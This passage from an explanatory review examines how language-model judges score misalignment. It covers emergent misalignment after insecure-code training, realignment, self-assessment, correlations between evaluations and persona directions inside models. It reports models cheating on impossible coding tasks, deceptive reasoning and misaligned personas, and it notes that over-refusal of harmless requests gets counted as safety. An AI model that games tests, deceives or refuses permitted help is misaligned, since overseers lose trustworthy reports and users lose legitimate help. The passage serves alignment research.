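Rao and colleagues also tracked the small set of extra weights that training adjusted, a measurement that requires no judge. Earlier research had linked a sudden change in the direction of such weights to the start of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw such a change in the first phase of training but not in later ones, and it didn't consistently match the judged misalignment rate.

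Other results suggest caution about realignment. OpenAI reported that training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment rate to 0%. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code could still give misaligned answers to prompts resembling code, even after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation.

### Fixed choices and self-descriptions

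*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* measured the same models with and without a judge. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them again on correct answers or secure code. Including the three original models, this gave 15.

To measure harmfulness, GPT-4.1 scored ten answers from each model to each of 320 provocative prompts, and only the most harmful answer to each prompt counted. For intentions, the models chose between fixed options, such as reducing harm as much as possible or accepting harm if it serves their goals. For self-assessment, they rated themselves or chose between labels such as "harmless" and "harmful". In one version, they answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a label. Simple rules scored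 the intentions and self-assessments, but the judge scored some badly formatted answers.

The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, where higher is worse.

| Training | Harmful answers (judge) | Harmful intentions (rules) | Self-assessed harmfulness (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
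| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The original models averaged 0.07 for harmful answers and 0 for harmful intentions. Across all 15 models, harmful answers had a rank correlation of 0.90 with intentions and 0.79 with self-assessment. This is good evidence that the judge's scores reflected something real. The 0.90 correlation means the two rankings share about 81% of their variance, which leaves at most 19% for anything specific to the judge. With only 15 models, though, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.7, which would leave about half the variance for anything specific to the judge.

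The judge's scores also conflict with the rule-based scores in one important case. The realigned trivia models are slightly more harmful than the models trained only on insecure code by the judge's scores, but much less harmful by both rule-scored measures. Taking the worst of ten answers may explain this, because a model that is usually harmless can still produce one bad answer. Or realignment may change what models say about themselves more than how they behave. The judge may also have reacted to some remaining feature of the answers.

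These three measures are all about harm, so their correlations help validate the judge but don't show that different kinds of misalignment go together. The self-assessments cover several traits, because models also rated themselves as good or evil, honest or dishonest, helpful or unhelpful, trusted or feared, and aligned or misaligned. The misaligned models' average score across all six pairs of labels was 0.53, compared with 0.04 for the original models and 0.19 after realignment.

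However, random answers would score about 0.5, and the study also gave 0.5 to ambiguous choices. The models trained on insecure code often gave random or code-like output, so some of their increase may reflect confusion. Confusion can't explain why the trivia models chose the harmful option 92% of the time.

Self-assessment also measures every trait by a shared method, the model's description of itself. A model that has learned to describe itself as bad may choose the bad label in every pair, just as a judge with a bad impression of a model may give it low scores on every rubric. The scores don't fit a single self-image perfectly, though. The full-sized trivia model scored worst on helpfulness (0.89) and least badly on good versus evil (0.56). The full-sized code model scored worst on good versus evil (0.66) and least badly on honesty (0.33).

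### Training a model on good traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried the opposite intervention in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. Their model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three.

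In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The researchers say the evaluations used different grading procedures, but they don't list the grader for each one, so the last column of the table is partly inferred from the kind of task.

| Evaluation | Comparison model | Health-trained model | Probable scoring |
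|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment questions | 0.840 | 0.877 | Language model judge |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | Language model judge |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Language model judge |
| Avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | A program could check it |

The gain is largest on the coding tasks, where tone should matter least because a model either cheats or doesn't. The gain on the misalignment questions wasn't statistically significant. But another test in the same paper weakens the coding result. When the researchers checked whether a monitor could catch bad behaviour, the model trained on all the subjects cheated on impossible coding tasks in 47.3% of cases, compared with 49.7% for the comparison model. The two tests may have used different tasks or definitions of cheating, which would explain why only one shows a large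 gain.

A judge may also have influenced the training. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and presumably a language model scored each response against them. The trained model may therefore have learned a style that this judge scores highly. If similar judges scored the evaluations, the trained model's scores could rise on many of them even if its conduct didn't change.

One control experiment counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten selected evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. Training for helpfulness probably also makes a model sound more polished and pleasant, so polish alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

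A more cautious manner could still be part of the explanation. The refusal rate on a set of alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. In cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals therefore can't be the whole cause, but the trained model could also have been more cautious in the answers it did give.

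Greater capability may also explain some of the gains, especially on evaluations that require accurate facts. The trained model scored 0.762 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with fixed answers, compared with 0.715 for the other model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the scores were 0.305 and 0.234. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the training did not harm capability.

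### Weak correlations among OpenAI's own models

Before the training experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 existing OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for capability. Both figures are higher than chance would produce. The first principal component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data.

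The researchers also calculated the component without one evaluation and used it to predict the models' ranks on that evaluation. The predictions correlated with the actual ranks at 0.288 on average, or 0.165 after the adjustment for capability.

However, this component isn't a general factor in the strict sense, because some of the 33 evaluations must have loadings close to zero or negative. Its eigenvalue is about 9.3, which is 28.2% of 33. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, with an average of 0.107, a sum that weights all the evaluations equally has a variance of 1 + 32 × 0.107, or about 4.4. The first component captures more than twice as much variance because it weights the evaluations very unequally. Even two tests of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, weren't strongly correlated.

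The average of 0.107 is far below the 0.54 that Petrova and Burden found with a single judge. A mixture of graders would lower the correlation if one judge's reaction had inflated it. But models from a single company probably differ less in alignment than models from nine providers, and this also lowers correlations. Differences in format between evaluations lower them too, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from changing the graders.

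### Why a shift in many traits is different from a correlation

In the training experiments, small changes in training moved dozens of scores in the same direction, yet those scores were only weakly correlated across OpenAI's existing models. These findings can both be true, because a correlation depends on how much the common cause varies among the models being compared.

Suppose the strength of a persona, *P*, raises every trait score by the same amount, and each trait also varies for reasons of its own, with a variance of 0.02. Two traits then correlate at

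*r* = variance of *P* / (variance of *P* + 0.02)

In two example groups of models, the persona has exactly the same effect on each trait. The first group has three original models at *P* = 0, six misaligned models at *P* = 1 and six partly realigned models at *P* = 0.3. The variance of *P* is about 0.17, and the traits correlate at 0.89. The second group consists of released models in which developers have kept the persona weak, so *P* has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The variance of *P* is then 0.0025, and the same traits correlate at 0.11.

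These numbers are invented to resemble the correlations in the two studies. They show that traits can have a strong common cause and still correlate weakly among ordinary models, and that including models deliberately made bad can produce high correlations.

Traits can correlate across models without a common cause inside any model if some developers work harder than others on every trait.

The two kinds of study therefore have different uses. A developer who wants to know whether training on honesty will reduce manipulation needs an experiment that changes the training. An evaluator who wants to predict an untested trait from tested ones in models already on the market needs correlations across those models.

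An experiment doesn't remove the judge's reaction to tone either, because training can change a model's tone as well as its conduct. Random assignment or a matched comparison model shows that the training caused the change in scores, but we need another way of scoring to know whether the training changed the model's conduct.

### Refusing many kinds of harm

Refusals are easier to score than most misaligned behaviour. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. The requests covered 18 kinds of harm, including theft and weapons. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million answers.

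The eigenvalue ratio of 7.37 mentioned earlier comes from these data, which GPT-5.2 labeled as the judge. It scored each answer from 1 (unsafe response) to 5 (safe refusal), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe. Two of the researchers checked 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93.2% to 96.6% of the safe-or-unsafe labels. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.80 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 also agreed well with Claude and Gemini judges on a further 9,450 answers.

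Tone is therefore unlikely to explain most of this result, because an answer that gives instructions for stealing a car is usually easy to distinguish from a refusal, whatever the tone.

The evidence for a single dimension has other weaknesses. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, run at different randomness settings. Configurations of Grok, xAI's model, gave unsafe answers 5.3% to 28.1% of the time, while no other family exceeded 11.8%. The first factor may therefore largely separate some versions of Grok from everything else. On a second set of requests, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, just above the researchers' threshold of 3, and they call this evidence borderline.

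Even a firm result would concern something much narrower than misalignment, because every request comes from a user and the model's main choice is whether to help. A model could refuse all 315 requests and still flatter users, hide its mistakes or resist correction. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests.

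The factor may also partly measure excessive caution. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 requests, and it classed 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One of these asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses such a request gets credit for safety, although it has failed to help someone protect themselves.

### Directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for a common cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A direction is a pattern across those numbers. If strengthening one direction makes many behaviours worse, this suggests the behaviours share a cause inside the model.

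Only some steps in OpenAI's research on the misaligned persona need a judge. The research uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features people can often interpret.

| Step | Needs a judge of the model's answers? |
|---|---|
| Train the autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's base model | No |
| Find features that become more active after training on wrong answers than on correct ones | No |
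| Examine the texts that activate a feature most | No |
| Compare a feature's activity with the misalignment rate | Yes |
| Strengthen or weaken the feature and score the new answers | Yes |

The first three steps are good evidence that training on wrong answers in different subjects activates the same feature. The texts that activate it most include quotations from a war criminal, a fictional villain and a misogynist, so the name "misaligned persona" seems reasonable. But such characters also speak in a distinctive way. Strengthening the feature might make the model sound villainous as well as give worse advice, and a judge's score combines both effects.

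Proposals to rob a bank are bad in any tone, so tone is unlikely to explain everything. Researchers could test this without a judge by strengthening the feature and counting the security flaws in the model's code and its wrong answers on TruthfulQA. If both increased while the model's score on a test of unrelated knowledge stayed the same, the feature would have a broad effect that a judge's reaction to tone could not explain.

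Other methods can use a judge at an earlier stage. To compute a persona vector, which is a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, researchers average the activations for answers that show the trait and subtract the average for answers that don't. If a judge sorts the answers, the vector can reflect the judge's sensitivity to tone.

Suppose the judge's score is *C* + *sT*, where *C* is how bad the conduct in an answer is, *T* is how hostile the answer sounds and *s* is the judge's sensitivity to tone. For simplicity, assume that *C* and *T* are unrelated and roughly normally distributed. If researchers split the answers at a cut-off score, the average difference in conduct between the two sets is proportional to the variance of *C*, and the average difference in tone is proportional to *s* times the variance of *T*. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and equal variances, the direction between the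 two sets contains half as much tone as conduct. At the same sensitivity, it contains equal amounts of both if the variance of tone is twice that of conduct.

Validating the direction with the same judge won't reveal the problem, because strengthening the direction makes the conduct worse and the tone more hostile, and both changes raise the misalignment score.

Rao and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found that models with different misalignment training had converging directions for misalignment. This could mean that the models became misaligned in the same way. But if one judge sorted the answers for each model, some of the similarity could come from the tone that this judge associates with misalignment.

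Replacing the judge with a perfect record of conduct would help but might not be enough. If harmful answers usually sound hostile, harmful and harmless answers will differ in tone even when every label is correct. Gupta and colleagues describe this problem in deception probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The developers of some probes acknowledge that their probes may detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself. To test this, Gupta and colleagues created cases in which a model makes harmless false statements because its instructions call for them, for example as part of a role. These cases involve no intent to deceive, so a probe that flags them is reacting to falsehood or to the style of the scene.

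Rewritten answers could provide a cleaner contrast. Researchers would pair harmful and harmless answers written in the same tone, have people check the conduct in each, and calculate the direction from those pairs. They could then strengthen that direction and measure several traits with programs or answer keys. This would let them find and test the direction without using a language model judge.
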